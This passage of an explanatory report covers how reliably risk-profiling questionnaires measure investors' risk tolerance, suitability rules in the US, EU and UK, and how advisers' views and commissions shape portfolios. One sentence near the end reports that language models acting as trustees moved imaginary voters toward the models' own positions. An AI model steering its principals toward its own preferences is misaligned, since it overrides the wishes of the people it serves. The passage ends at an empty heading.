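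If all of a person's choices are between two options and equally consistent, one can work backwards from their agreement with themselves, *a*, to the best achievable match rate:

best match rate = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) ÷ 2

With *a* = 0.745, this gives 0.85 again. But people are rarely equally consistent about everything. A woman might always give the same answer to half of an agent's questions and in effect flip a coin on the other half. She would agree with herself 75% of the time (100% on one half and 50% on the other), and no agent could predict more than 75% of her answers. The man who likes soup agrees with himself almost as often, but an agent could predict up to 85% of his answers.

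The students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment were somewhere in between. They were almost perfectly consistent on the easy pairs, but on the difficult ones an average of 46% gave mixed answers when asked three times, with gaps in between. If all the students were equally consistent, each would have picked their usual lottery about 81% of the time on these pairs. A single figure for a person's consistency therefore depends heavily on how many hard questions the researcher included.

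### Changes of mind in a crash

A stock market crash might shift almost everyone's true score at once, and the correlation between two tests is a poor way to detect that. If every client's score fell by exactly eight points, the differences between clients would stay the same, and so would the correlation. To find such a shift, researchers have to compare average scores before and after the crash. Random errors largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of people, so a large change in the average needs another explanation.

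An Italian bank surveyed its clients in the summer of 2007, and 666 of them answered the same questions again in June 2009, after the 2008 crash (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2018, *Time varying risk aversion*). One question asked how much financial risk they would take for a higher return. The share who wanted no risk, even if that meant a low return, rose from 16% to 43%.

Another question asked clients to imagine two doors, one with €10,000 behind it and one with nothing. They could pick a door or take a smaller but certain sum, which the interviewer raised in steps from €100 until they accepted. Picking a door is worth €5,000 on average, so a client who accepts €4,000 gives up €1,000 to avoid the gamble, an amount economists call the risk premium. The average premium rose from €973 in 2007 to €2,215 in 2009, and the median from €1,000 to €3,500.

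Guiso and colleagues used the bank's records to check whether the clients had become more cautious because they were poorer. Among the 295 clients who had lost nothing on their investments, the average risk premium rose from €649 to €2,260, about as much as for everyone else. Retired people and government employees, whose incomes were safe, also became more cautious. The researchers suspect that fear caused the change. In a separate experiment, students who watched five minutes of a gruesome horror film had a risk premium 27% higher than students who did not. The effect came entirely from students who disliked horror films. This shows that fear can produce such a change, but not that it did so among the bank's clients.

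The figures from the door game may partly reflect impatience. The rise came largely from people who accepted the first offer of €100, and accepting an offer also ended the question. The 2009 survey was a 12-minute telephone call, so some clients who seemed extremely afraid of risk may just have wanted to end the call. Impatience is a less convincing explanation for the answers to the other question, because every answer took equally long. Those answers also had some connection with behaviour. In the months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, clients whose answers had become more cautious sold an average of 5.2% of their assets a month, compared with 2.1% for the rest, although the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

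Other studies of the crash found less movement. Hoffmann, Post and Pennings (2013), in *Individual investor perceptions and behavior during the financial crisis*, combined monthly surveys of investors with records of their trades. Risk tolerance fell in the worst months, but it fluctuated less than investors' expectations of returns. *Retirement investor risk tolerance in tranquil and crisis periods* (2011) reports only a small rise in retirement savers' average risk aversion between early 2007 and late 2008. Gerrans, Faff and Hartnett (2015), in *Individual financial risk tolerance and the global financial crisis*, found that investors' risk tolerance changed little. They think events may change it gradually, but they reject the popular view that it rises and falls with the market.

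Timing might explain some of the disagreement. A survey of brokerage customers in England found no change in risk attitudes between September 2008 and June 2009. Guiso and colleagues suggest that its first round came too late, when the crisis was already under way. But timing cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the study of retirement savers also started in calm conditions and found only a small change.

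A better explanation may be that the questions measured different things. Risk perception, meaning how dangerous a person thinks an investment is, can change while risk tolerance stays the same. An investor who would always accept a 20% loss may sell after a 15% loss if she now expects the market to fall by half. That new fear will change her answer to a question about how much investment risk she wants, but it may not change her answers to a questionnaire about her general attitudes. This does not fully explain the door game, where the odds were fifty-fifty in both years and clients still became more cautious. Tolerance itself may well have fallen temporarily, but we cannot tell from two surveys two years apart.

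### The case for well-built questionnaires

Defenders of risk-profiling questionnaires argue that critics blame people for the faults of bad tests. These defenders call a questionnaire psychometric if its designers tried out many questions on large groups and kept those whose answers were consistent with each other and stayed similar on a retest. On this view, a score that jumps around with the market is due more to poor questions than to the client.

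Much of the evidence for this comes from FinaMetrica, a company that sells such a questionnaire. Its scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, like those in the worked example. In Morningstar's *10 myths about risk tolerance and its measurement*, the company cites about 800,000 completed tests, monthly average scores from 1999 to 2015, and its own white paper. The white paper describes six studies that it says confirm that risk tolerance is stable. Two of those studies retested people across the turmoil of 2007 to 2009.

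The monthly averages are weaker evidence than the retests because different people took the test each month. Steady averages make it less likely that a crash moved everyone's score in the same direction, but they don't show whether a particular client would get the same score twice. Half the clients' scores could rise and half could fall without changing the average.

Academic studies are not always independent of the company, either. Gerrans and colleagues used FinaMetrica's data. Van de Venter, Michayluk and Davey (2012), in *A longitudinal study of financial risk tolerance*, followed the same investors for five years and found only a small change, but Geoff Davey is from FinaMetrica. Santacruz (2008), in *Investor Risk Tolerance and General Economic Mood*, thanks Davey and a colleague for their company's support of academic research and for access to its database. These ties don't make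 the findings wrong, and researchers who want thousands of repeated tests have few other sources. Still, a company that sells a test benefits from the conclusion that its scores last, so a retest by someone with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence than another white paper.

*The intertemporal persistence of Risk Tolerance Scores*, a white paper based on an international panel, reports that people's first scores explained more than 60% of the variation in their later scores, which corresponds to a correlation of at least about 0.77. That is well above the 0.61 that Bagaïni and colleagues estimated for the average self-report. The questionnaire's reliability may be higher still, because some people's actual risk tolerance will have changed between the tests. However, people who took the second test in 2011, 2012 or 2013 scored lower than those who took it in 2014 or 2015.

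Good questionnaires therefore seem to reach roughly the reliability of 0.8 assumed in the worked example, which is good enough for describing a group but imprecise for one person. Each score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between two scores from an unchanged client has a standard deviation of about 6.3. If the crash investor scored 58 in January and 50 in March, her agent could not be confident that her risk tolerance had fallen, even while she was telling it to sell everything, because about one unchanged client in ten would drop that far by chance.

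## Whether questionnaire answers predict investors' behaviour

Suppose a questionnaire covers only a client's date of birth, annual income and planned retirement year. Most clients would give the same answers a month later, so its reliability would be close to 1. But the firm would be wrong to call the result a "risk tolerance score", because none of the questions concerns how much risk the client is willing to take. Real questionnaires have milder versions of this flaw. In *Risk Profiling and Tolerance*, the investment strategist Klement (2018) complains that many questionnaires presented as measures of risk tolerance in fact measure risk capacity, or the reverse.

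The CFA Institute's *Investment Risk Profiling* (2020), a guide from a professional body for investment analysts, describes several ways to check a questionnaire's validity. A questionnaire has content validity if experts think its questions suit the subject. It has concurrent validity if its scores correlate with other signs of risk-taking, such as owning more shares and less cash. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast later behaviour, such as who will react badly when the market falls. An AI agent needs predictive validity most, because it acts some time after asking the questions.

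The three-question form would fail the content check but might have passable concurrent validity, because younger people tend to hold somewhat more of their savings in shares. A score can therefore correlate with behaviour without measuring what its name suggests.

### The ceiling on any correlation

Random error limits how well even a valid questionnaire can predict anything. Suppose researchers correlate questionnaire scores with some measure of behaviour, and the errors in the two are unrelated. The errors then add to the variance of each measure but not to what the two have in common, so the correlation shrinks:

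observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the behaviour measure)

The observed correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, because the true correlation cannot exceed 1. Kuzniak, Rabbani and colleagues analysed 160,279 responses to a widely used risk-tolerance scale and estimated its reliability at 0.77. Suppose the behaviour is the share of a portfolio that a client sells in one crash. That depends partly on luck, such as whether she was on holiday that week, so its reliability might be 0.5 (an invented figure). The observed correlation could then be at most √(0.77 × 0.5), or about 0.62.

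Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that another explains. Here that share is at most 0.385, so even if tolerance and luck were the only things that drove selling, the scores would leave more than 60% of the variation unexplained. The true maximum may be lower, because the figure of 0.77 is based on how well answers to different questions agree within one sitting, and the client's mood that day can inflate that agreement.

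### Where the 15% comes from

The best-known criticism of risk-profiling questionnaires is that they explain little of the variation in how much investors hold in risky assets. Klement, in *Investor Risk Profiling* (2015), says they typically explain 5% to 15% of it.

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014), the main study he cites, used the records of Canadian firms that sell mutual funds through advisers. The main sample had 581,044 clients. Foerster and colleagues tried to explain the share of each client's portfolio that was in equities, using 33 variables, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon, income, wealth, occupation and financial knowledge. Together these explained 13.1% of the variation. Knowing all of them would reduce the typical error in guessing a client's equity share by only about 7% (√(1 − 0.131) ≈ 0.93).

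Yet in the same data, stated tolerance was strongly linked to holdings. The least tolerant clients had about 40% of their portfolios in equities on average, and the most tolerant about 80%. Both findings can be true because few clients were at the cautious end. More than four-fifths rated their tolerance as moderate or higher. With other characteristics equal, clients with high tolerance held only about nine percentage points more in equities than those with moderate tolerance. An agent that knew a client's category could make a reasonable guess about the average equity share in that category, but not about that client's own share.

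The 13.1% figure is also a poor test of questionnaires in general. Klement describes the measure of tolerance as answers to simple hypothetical questions, but according to Foerster and colleagues, clients were placed in categories such as "low to moderate", each with a short description of how such an investor feels about risk and return. That is closer to asking people to label themselves than to giving them a psychometric test. Mazzoli and Palmucci (2025), in *Reconciling Self-Assessed with Psychometric Risk Tolerance*, note that earlier research had found a gap between the two. Clients also gave this information when they first met the adviser, often years before the researchers measured their holdings.

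If the ceiling in the selling example applied here too, 13.1% would be about a third of the most any questionnaire could achieve, which is better than it first sounds but leaves much room for improvement.

### Klement's diagnosis

Klement mostly blames the questions, which he says rely too much on socio-economic facts and imaginary situations. The Canadian data support him on the first point. After Foerster and colleagues controlled for other characteristics, clients with different incomes had almost the same share in equities, and women's share was only 1.3 percentage points lower than men's. Self-employed clients had a slightly higher share than others, although standard theory implies they should hold less because their incomes are less secure.

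Klement's evidence on imaginary situations is an experiment with 489 people recruited online. Some imagined that they had put half their savings into a stock, others $100, and others $10 million. They then said whether they would buy more, do nothing or sell if the price rose by 10% or fell by 10%, 30% or 50%. The share who said they would sell was typically about a third higher with $10 million invested than with half their savings. He concludes that questionnaires probably make people look bolder than they are, because existing ones describe losses as percentages or small sums.

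However, the versions differed in the loss they described as well as in wording, and people can reasonably react differently to losing $1 million than to losing a tenth of half their savings. Klement also did not observe what any of these people did with real money, so the experiment cannot show which version predicts real selling. It does show that answers to "what would you do?" depend on how large a loss people picture, and when a question gives only a percentage, they have to imagine the amount. The CFA Institute advises against asking investors to predict their own reaction to a crash at all, since they are generally bad at it, especially while prices are rising.

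Klement would rather learn about a client's life. He cites research showing that people who lived through the Great Depression as children were less likely to own stocks even 40 years later, and that people who move to a community where stock ownership is 10 percentage points more common become about 4 points more likely to own stocks. An adviser could therefore ask what markets were like when the client first invested, and how her parents and siblings handled money. He thinks the best source would be a diary in which the client recorded each trade and the reason for it, but few investors keep one, so the adviser may have to use old bank statements instead.

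These suggestions are sensible, but Klement does not test whether they predict behaviour better than a questionnaire. Growing up in the Depression affects a generation on average, and Klement himself warns that applying such generalisations to individuals could do more harm than good. A client's past trades are more specific to her, but they can mislead if she has since learned from a mistake. Klement also says that the influence of family, friends and advisers helps reveal an investor's risk profile. If a client owns a lot of shares because her adviser likes them, knowing the adviser helps to predict her portfolio but is little evidence of what she wants.

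### One investor, several profiles

Methods that all measured risk tolerance well would roughly agree about the same person. Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared six ways of measuring people's attitudes to risk. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* reports that 88% of people in this comparison switched at least once between risk-averse (preferring a sure amount to a gamble worth the same on average) and risk-seeking (preferring the gamble).

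The figure is compatible with methods that contain some information about people, because six methods give each person many opportunities to switch. Suppose everyone is really one type or the other, and each method independently identifies the right type 70% of the time. The chance that all six agree is 0.7⁶ + 0.3⁶, or about 12%, so 88% of people would switch even though every method is usually right. But a method that mistakes a cautious person for a bold one three times in ten is too unreliable to decide how to invest that person's savings, and it is not obvious which method to prefer. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) say in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* that researchers have reached no consensus on which gives the most accurate estimates.

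Disagreement between the questionnaires that firms use matters more to clients. Rice (2005), whose thesis Klement summarises, collected 131 of them from US investment firms and advisers. They had between 1 and 49 questions, and 35% did not ask when the client would need the money. 11% asked the client to choose a risk profile or portfolio, which is what the questionnaire was supposed to work out. Rice then examined what firms would recommend to a client who chose the most cautious answer to every question. The recommended share in equities ranged from 0% to 70%, and since her answers were fully consistent, the difference came from how firms used them. If she had $100,000 and share prices fell by 40%, she would lose nothing on shares at one firm and $28,000 at another.

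In Italy, Marinelli and Mazzoli (2010) gave three firms' questionnaires to 100 people. Any two of the questionnaires put between 51% and 60% of people in different categories, according to Linciano and Soccorso's *La rilevazione della tolleranza al rischio degli investitori attraverso il questionario* (2012). Some of this disagreement would have happened anyway, since even a fairly reliable questionnaire often puts a client who takes it twice in two different categories. Linciano and Soccorso add that the disagreement might be harmless if the firms serve different purposes, since the same person may sensibly want safe bonds from one and risky investments from another. This is true only if the firms know which purpose the client has in mind.

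Linciano and Soccorso, who worked for Consob, Italy's financial markets regulator, also examined 20 questionnaires in use at Italian firms. They judged only two to be clear and valid enough. The others mixed up the client's attitude to risk, capacity for loss and purpose in investing, and their wording was often hard to understand. On average, the questionnaires had nine questions about knowledge and experience but only about one about attitude to risk, and two didn't ask about attitude to risk at all. Many asked clients to rate their own knowledge, or to choose between labels such as "balanced" and "aggressive", where a client may pick "balanced" because it sounds more respectable.

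Fourteen of the 20 firms said they had checked the quality of their questionnaire, but not all of them had tried it on a sample of clients. One firm had compared clients' portfolios with their profiles. Linciano and Soccorso object that this comparison does not test the questions, because a mismatch might mean that the firm had sold clients the wrong products.

Consob's *Discussion Paper no. 11 published* (2022) describes a follow-up on 22 Italian banks, which found that questionnaires had since become more complete and easier to understand. But banks still asked clients to rate their own financial knowledge, and some gave too little extra weight to the more important questions. The follow-up assessed the forms and the scoring rules, so it does not show that the new scores predict investors' behaviour any better.

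### What people expect to earn

Even a perfect measure of risk tolerance would not be enough to predict what someone buys, because the choice also depends on what they think the investment will earn. In a standard model of portfolio choice, which goes back to the economist Robert Merton, the best share to hold in equities is

share in equities = expected extra return ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns)

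where the extra return is what equities earn above cash, and risk aversion is a number that is higher for people with less tolerance. Suppose two investors both have a risk aversion of 3 and both think that equity returns have a standard deviation of 20% a year, which makes the variance 0.04. One expects equities to beat cash by 3% a year and should hold 0.03 ÷ 0.12, or 25%. The other expects 6% and should hold 50%. A questionnaire that measured their tolerance perfectly would give them the same score.

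Sivarajan (2018), in *Risk Tolerance, Return Expectations and Other Factors Impacting Investment Decisions*, surveyed 192 investors and 155 financial advisers in Canada. Return expectations and demographic characteristics were important predictors of how much risk the investors took and how much the advisers recommended, but risk-tolerance questionnaires were not. Sivarajan and Oscar De Bruijn later published the research in a journal. Swedroe (2021), in *How useful are risk tolerance questionnaires?*, summarises their suggestion that people's attitudes to risk may be fairly stable even in volatile markets, while their expectations of risk and return change, and their behaviour changes as a result.

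This fits the evidence that risk perception moved more than risk tolerance in the 2008 crisis, but it does not show that questionnaires are useless. If the true correlation between scores and risk-taking were 0.1, a simple test on a sample of 192 people would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. The investors were also mostly wealthy, and wealthy people may vary less in risk tolerance than the public does. Expectations may also partly follow from behaviour, since someone who already owns a lot of shares has a reason to believe that the shares will do well.

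An agent can ask a client what returns she expects as well as how much risk she will take. If she wants half her money in shares because she thinks they return 15% a year, the agent should correct that expectation before it treats her request as a sign that she is willing to take risks.

### Tolerance, emotion and capacity

Greg Davies, a specialist in behavioural finance, thinks much of the confusion comes from using one name for different things. In a 2017 essay for the CFA Institute, he uses "risk tolerance" only for a person's stable, considered willingness to take risk over the long term. He distinguishes it from risk capacity and from "behavioural risk attitudes", the changeable feelings that show in people's day-to-day behaviour.

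Davies illustrates this with an imaginary investor called Christy, who invests $1 million for ten years. At first he supposes that she will never need the money and won't look at it during that time, so only her long-term risk tolerance matters. Then he supposes that she must spend the whole sum on a single purchase in year ten. Her risk tolerance is unchanged, but her risk capacity shrinks as the date approaches, and in the last few days she should take no risk at all. Finally, he supposes that she checks her portfolio and gets frightened. He argues that most people who sell at the bottom of a crisis do so out of fear rather than because they have run out of money.

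Davies thinks an adviser should adjust the portfolio to Christy's capacity but mostly help her resist her fear, for instance by reporting results over longer periods. He allows small concessions to her fear if they keep her invested. A questionnaire that combines everything into one score cannot support this approach, because an adviser who sees a low score does not know whether to sell her shares or reassure her.

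Even people who know about the mixing find it hard to avoid. The CFA Institute's guide warns against averaging subjective questions with objective ones about time horizon or capacity. Its own scoring sheet keeps capacity separate, but adds together the client's tolerance, knowledge, experience, past reactions to losses and view of how risky the stock market is, giving a total between 6 and 30. If a client calls the market "very safe" in a boom and "very risky" in a crash, her total drops four points, although by Davies's definition her risk tolerance may not have changed.

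If Davies is right, we should expect a low correlation between questionnaire scores and holdings, because holdings reflect fear and risk capacity as well as risk tolerance. He says that nobody should infer long-term tolerance from investment choices, and that a simple psychometric questionnaire is hard to beat. But his main evidence for such questionnaires is that their scores are stable and distinguish between people, which is also true of dates of birth, and those don't measure risk tolerance. If no behaviour counts as evidence against a score, it is hard to see how anyone could discover that the score was measuring the wrong thing.

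### Are holdings a fair test?

Davies's view is one version of a wider objection to Klement's figure, that what people own is a poor guide to what they want. Portfolios can change through inertia alone. An investor who starts with $50,000 in shares and $50,000 in bonds and never trades will have 67% in shares if the shares double and the bonds stay flat. Sales pressure also affects what people own, and in the Canadian data, knowing who a client's adviser was more than doubled the share of variation explained. Some investors make mistakes, such as buying a fund they wrongly believe is safe.

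The objection is correct that the 13.1% figure does not measure how badly questionnaires capture tolerance. Holdings are such a poor measure of tolerance that even an excellent questionnaire would look bad when judged against them. But defenders of questionnaires cannot then use holdings as evidence in their favour. Kuzniak and colleagues treat the fact that people with higher scores are more likely to own equities as a sign of validity, which is weaker evidence if ownership reveals little about what people want. The Canadian advisers also had their clients' stated tolerance in front of them when they recommended funds, so some of the link between tolerance and holdings may show only that advisers followed the form. The 13.1% figure could therefore overstate how well questionnaires capture tolerance as well as understate it.

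A better test would use decisions that clients clearly made for themselves, such as selling in a crash without being advised to. There is little evidence of this kind. Even the weak link between caution and selling among the Italian bank's clients relies on a second survey, conducted after the sales it was used to explain.

Which decisions a questionnaire score should be tested against also depends on how the agent will use it. If the agent needs to know whether an investor will order a sale during a crash, her score should predict panic selling. If it is choosing a portfolio for her to keep for twenty years, it would learn more by asking earlier clients with similar scores, years after they invested, whether they were glad of the risk they took.

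## Suitability: the legal duty to ask before advising

Investment firms ask clients about risk partly because the law requires it, regardless of how well the answers predict behaviour. Suitability is the legal requirement that investment advice fit the client's circumstances, aims and risk profile. Firms must learn about their clients to meet this requirement, so in practice it is a duty to ask. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain have enforced it for years, and their experience shows how a firm can ask the required questions and still give bad advice.

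### The American rules

The older American version is Rule 2111 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which the government supervises. A broker who recommends a security must have a reasonable basis for believing that it suits the customer. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* also requires the broker to make a reasonable effort to learn the customer's "investment profile", which includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. The broker may leave out one of these only after documenting specifically why it is irrelevant to that customer.

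The broker then has to pass three tests set by FINRA. He must understand the product well enough to judge that it is suitable for "at least some investors". He must have reason to think that it suits this customer. And if he controls the account, the trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each would be fine alone. For example, a $100,000 account that pays $1,700 a month in commissions and fees has to earn 20.4% a year to break even, and no level of risk tolerance the customer reports could justify that.

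Since 2020, a stricter Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, Regulation Best Interest, has replaced Rule 2111 for recommendations to individuals about their personal investments. The government's online copy, eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, still showed the rule in force in August 2026. The list of things to find out is almost unchanged, but the broker has to do more with the answers. He must act in the customer's best interest when he makes the recommendation, and must not put his own interest first. The care obligation requires him to understand the "potential risks, rewards, and costs" of what he recommends (Securities and Exchange Commission, 2022). The text of the old suitability rule did not mention costs.

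SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary of the rule by the securities industry's trade association, notes that the SEC left out stricter wording that would have required brokers to advise "without regard to" their own financial interest. A broker can therefore still earn a commission on the fund he recommends, as long as he discloses and manages the conflict.

A separate law covers investment advisers, who charge for advice itself. They owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of care and loyalty. SEC officials explain in the *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care* that this duty applies to the entire relationship, whereas Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation.

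The difference would have mattered to the crash investor, who bought a share fund in January and wanted to sell everything in March. Suppose she bought it on a broker's recommendation and lost her job in February. The broker would have had no duty to find out about the job unless he had agreed to monitor her account. An adviser with a continuing relationship would have had to keep his information about her finances reasonably up to date. If she ordered the sale in March, the broker could carry it out without asking anything, because he had not recommended it. If she asked him what to do and he told her to keep the fund, that would count as a recommendation, and he would need to know enough about her to justify it.

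### The European rules

Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that give advice or manage portfolios to learn about their clients (European Securities and Markets Authority [ESMA], *Article 25 Assessment of suitability and appropriateness and reporting to clients*). According to ESMA's *Final Report* (2022), they must learn about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and investment objectives (including risk tolerance).

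European law already separates risk capacity from risk tolerance, since a recommendation has to fit both. The house buyer in the earlier example scored 9 on an invented questionnaire because her willingness to take risks offset her need for the deposit within a year. A European firm that gave her the balanced portfolio based on that total would probably break the law, since she could not afford the loss.

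Under more detailed EU rules, a firm must not recommend anything if it cannot get the information it needs or if nothing it sells is suitable. A firm that automates its advice remains responsible for the suitability assessment under *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, the version of these rules that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Regulators have also enforced this principle against robo-advisers.

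Under ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, firms should not simply accept clients' ratings of their own knowledge, and should look for contradictions in their answers, such as a client who knows little about investing but wants to take large risks. The 2022 revision added "sustainability preferences", under which a client may specify a minimum share of the portfolio for environmentally sustainable investments. Many clients will never have thought about such a figure, so their answer may depend on which numbers the firm mentions first, as with the prices that students gave for a keyboard.

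A European firm has to ask much less if it gives no advice, as ESMA (2022) sets out:

| How the client buys | What the firm must find out | What happens if the answers are poor or missing |
|---|---|---|
| With advice, or through a managed portfolio | Knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses, aims and risk tolerance | The firm may not recommend the product |
| A complex product without advice | Knowledge and experience | The firm warns the client, who may usually go ahead |
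| A simple product on the client's own initiative | Nothing | The firm warns the client that it has not checked |

Only the top row involves what the client wants. A client who fully understands a dangerous product can pass the check in the middle row even if the product is a terrible choice for them.

### Changes in late 2026

The EU spent several years trying to tighten these rules through a package called the Retail Investment Strategy. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2025. According to FinTech Global's *EU deal tightens retail investment rules to protect consumers*, the deal would have required suitability assessments to be based on "proportionate and necessary" information about the client. In November 2026 the Parliament unexpectedly rejected the main part of the package by 300 votes to 286.

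Opponents objected for different reasons. The Social Democrat René Repasi complained that the rules would have overloaded consumers with information and did not ban commissions, while the conservative Markus Ferber objected to another layer of regulation, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*. The Parliament approved a separate regulation on the information sheets that come with investment products, and the rejected directive went to the Council, which represents the member states, according to *Plenary round-up* (2026) from EPRS, the Parliament's research service.

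In early December, in a lobbyist's often sarcastic newsletter, *EU Friday*, Mulder (2026) described a paper that aimed to save the directive by removing much of it. The paper proposed dropping both a test of whether commissions benefit clients and an annual statement of what those commissions had cost them. Even the original version would have changed little soon. In its June summary, *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, the law firm Linklaters expected most of it to apply from around 2029. The existing duties remain in force until the Council and Parliament agree.

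Britain is moving towards letting firms ask customers fewer questions before making a suggestion. In April 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) launched "targeted support", which lets a firm suggest something to a group of people with shared characteristics, such as savers with a lot of cash and no investments, without working out what is best for each of them. Four months later, Professional Adviser's *Editor's view* (2026) found that more firms were starting to take it up. By December, 19 firms had permission to offer it, according to *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026).

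That month the FCA also published its final rules on narrower personal advice in *PS26/27* (2026). From June 2027, a firm that advises on one decision, such as where to invest a lump sum, will need only the information relevant to that decision. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* adds that firms need not use "complex psychometric tools or detailed questionnaires" to assess a client's attitude to risk. They may not have to assess the client's experience if the product is also meant for people with none.

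The case for a shorter assessment is that a thorough one costs money, and many people who cannot afford full advice get none. But a single question about risk is usually less reliable than a well-built questionnaire, so it will put more clients in the wrong category. Firms can avoid the worst mistakes by still asking factual questions, such as when the client will need the money.

### Faulty tools

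British regulators have examined the problems that arise when firms rely on bad questionnaires. In March 2011 the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, published a review called *Assessing suitability*. It found that nine of the 11 risk-profiling tools examined had weaknesses that could produce flawed results. The regulator also reviewed investment advice it had judged unsuitable since 2008. In about half of those cases, the investment did not match the risk the customer was willing and able to take.

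We cannot tell from these figures how much British advice was unsuitable, because the regulator started from cases that had already failed and did not choose firms at random. A weakness in a tool also does not mean that every client got a bad result. But the problems the regulator found were basic. Some tools were too sensitive to a single answer, some described their risk categories vaguely, and some advisers used tools without understanding how they worked.

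The invented three-question form from earlier in the report has the first of these problems. A client who scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 is "cautious". If she is unsure what she would do after a 20% fall and ticks "wait" instead of "sell some", she scores 6 and becomes "balanced". A firm could then sell her many more shares because she changed her answer to one hypothetical question.

The regulator was also concerned about tools that could not identify people who should not invest at all. The invented form has this problem too, because its lowest possible score, 3, still leads to a cautious portfolio. Someone who cannot afford to lose anything needs a savings account, but the form cannot recommend one. A good adviser would notice this, but an adviser who trusts the tool, or a computer that follows it, may not.

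### The adviser's own taste

Even an accurate profile is of little use if the adviser gives everyone roughly the same portfolio. Canadian firms also have to collect information about their clients, and *Retail Financial Advice*, by Foerster, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, used this information. An early version of the paper gave the 13.1% figure discussed in the last section. In the version published in 2017, client characteristics explained about 12% of the variation in how much clients held in shares. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to about 30%.

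Knowing a client's adviser as well as the client's characteristics would reduce the typical error in guessing the client's equity share by about 16%, more than twice the reduction from the characteristics alone. The adviser's identity was therefore more useful for predicting a portfolio than everything the client had disclosed.

Foerster and colleagues compared the portfolios of the same clients under different advisers and found that the adviser still made a large difference. This suggests that the adviser's influence can't be explained alone by bold clients choosing bold advisers, which would make the choice of adviser a sign of something the form missed about the client. They also found that an adviser's own portfolio strongly predicted what his clients held. An adviser who kept most of his own savings in shares tended to put his clients into shares too.

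In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) looked further into how Canadian advisers invested their own money. Many traded often, bought funds that had recently done well and favoured expensive, actively managed funds, just as their clients did. They continued to do so after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress, so most seem to have believed in the advice they gave.

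Two advisers who agree about a client's risk tolerance can recommend different amounts of shares if one expects higher returns. The client may be paying for that judgement, so an adviser's views are not always a distortion, but her portfolio then partly reflects a preference or forecast that she never expressed. The language models that voted as trustees had a similar effect when they moved imaginary voters towards the models' own positions.

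The law does little to prevent this. It requires the adviser to collect information and to be able to justify each recommendation, but an adviser with strong views can usually justify the portfolio he would have chosen anyway.

### Commissions

Advisers may also know what would be best for a client but have a reason not to recommend it. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained people posing as ordinary savers on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Each visitor brought one of several portfolios. One chased recent returns, one held a lot of stock in a single company, and one was a sensible mix of low-fee index funds, which track the market.

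The researchers chose these portfolios because they affected the advisers' interests differently. Chasing returns is bad for most savers but good for advisers who earn money when clients trade. A low-fee index portfolio is good for most savers but earns an adviser little if the client leaves it alone. Advisers tended to support the visitors who chased returns. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even to visitors who already had the diversified, low-fee portfolio.

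The visits were first meetings in one American city in 2008, long before Regulation Best Interest. Some advisers may have believed in active funds, as the Canadian ones did, and the design cannot completely separate belief from self-interest because both lead to the same recommendation. The visits do show that the advice was often worse than doing nothing.

The market for variable annuities, which combine investment funds with insurance, offers more direct evidence that pay influences what brokers sell. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, estimated that sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement savings. Sales of high-cost variable annuities then fell by 52%, although a court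 struck down the rule in 2018. Other things also changed in those years, but sales of cheaper annuities did not fall as sharply, which suggests that brokers and insurers responded to the rule.

These brokers already had their clients' ages, incomes and risk tolerance on file, so they could have given better advice without asking anything new. Britain took a different approach and banned commissions on most new investment advice from the end of 2012. The rejected EU package would have kept commissions and made firms justify them.

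### Many products for one profile

Most of the advice in the Boston visits was probably legal at the time. A saver with a moderate tolerance for risk can sensibly own an index fund, an active fund that holds similar shares or any of hundreds of others. An adviser who asks every question on the list and interprets the answers correctly is still left with many suitable products, and the suitability test does not determine which one he should choose.

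Fees show how much the choice can matter. Suppose a client invests $50,000 for 20 years, and that two funds with nearly identical shares both earn 6% a year before costs. One charges 0.2% a year and the other 2%, so they grow at 5.8% and 4%:

cheap fund: $50,000 × 1.058²⁰ ≈ $154,400

expensive fund: $50,000 × 1.04²⁰ ≈ $109,600

Both funds carry the same risk and fit the same profile, but the client ends up almost $45,000 poorer with the second. In the Canadian data, advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, 1.5 percentage points more than funds that automatically adjust their mix of shares and bonds to the investor's age.

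Regulators have tried to narrow the set of suitable products. ESMA's guidelines, as described in its 2018 report on them, require firms to consider whether an equivalent product would fit the client's profile at a lower cost or with less complexity. Regulation Best Interest likewise requires brokers to consider costs and reasonably available alternatives. Both duties depend heavily on what counts as an equivalent or an alternative. A bank that sells only its own funds can compare them only with each other, and an adviser who believes a certain manager is unusually skilled will not regard an index fund as equivalent.

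A shopping agent would have the same weakness if it bought the first television that met every stated need. It would have followed its principal's instructions, but she might still have paid $300 too much.

### The signed form

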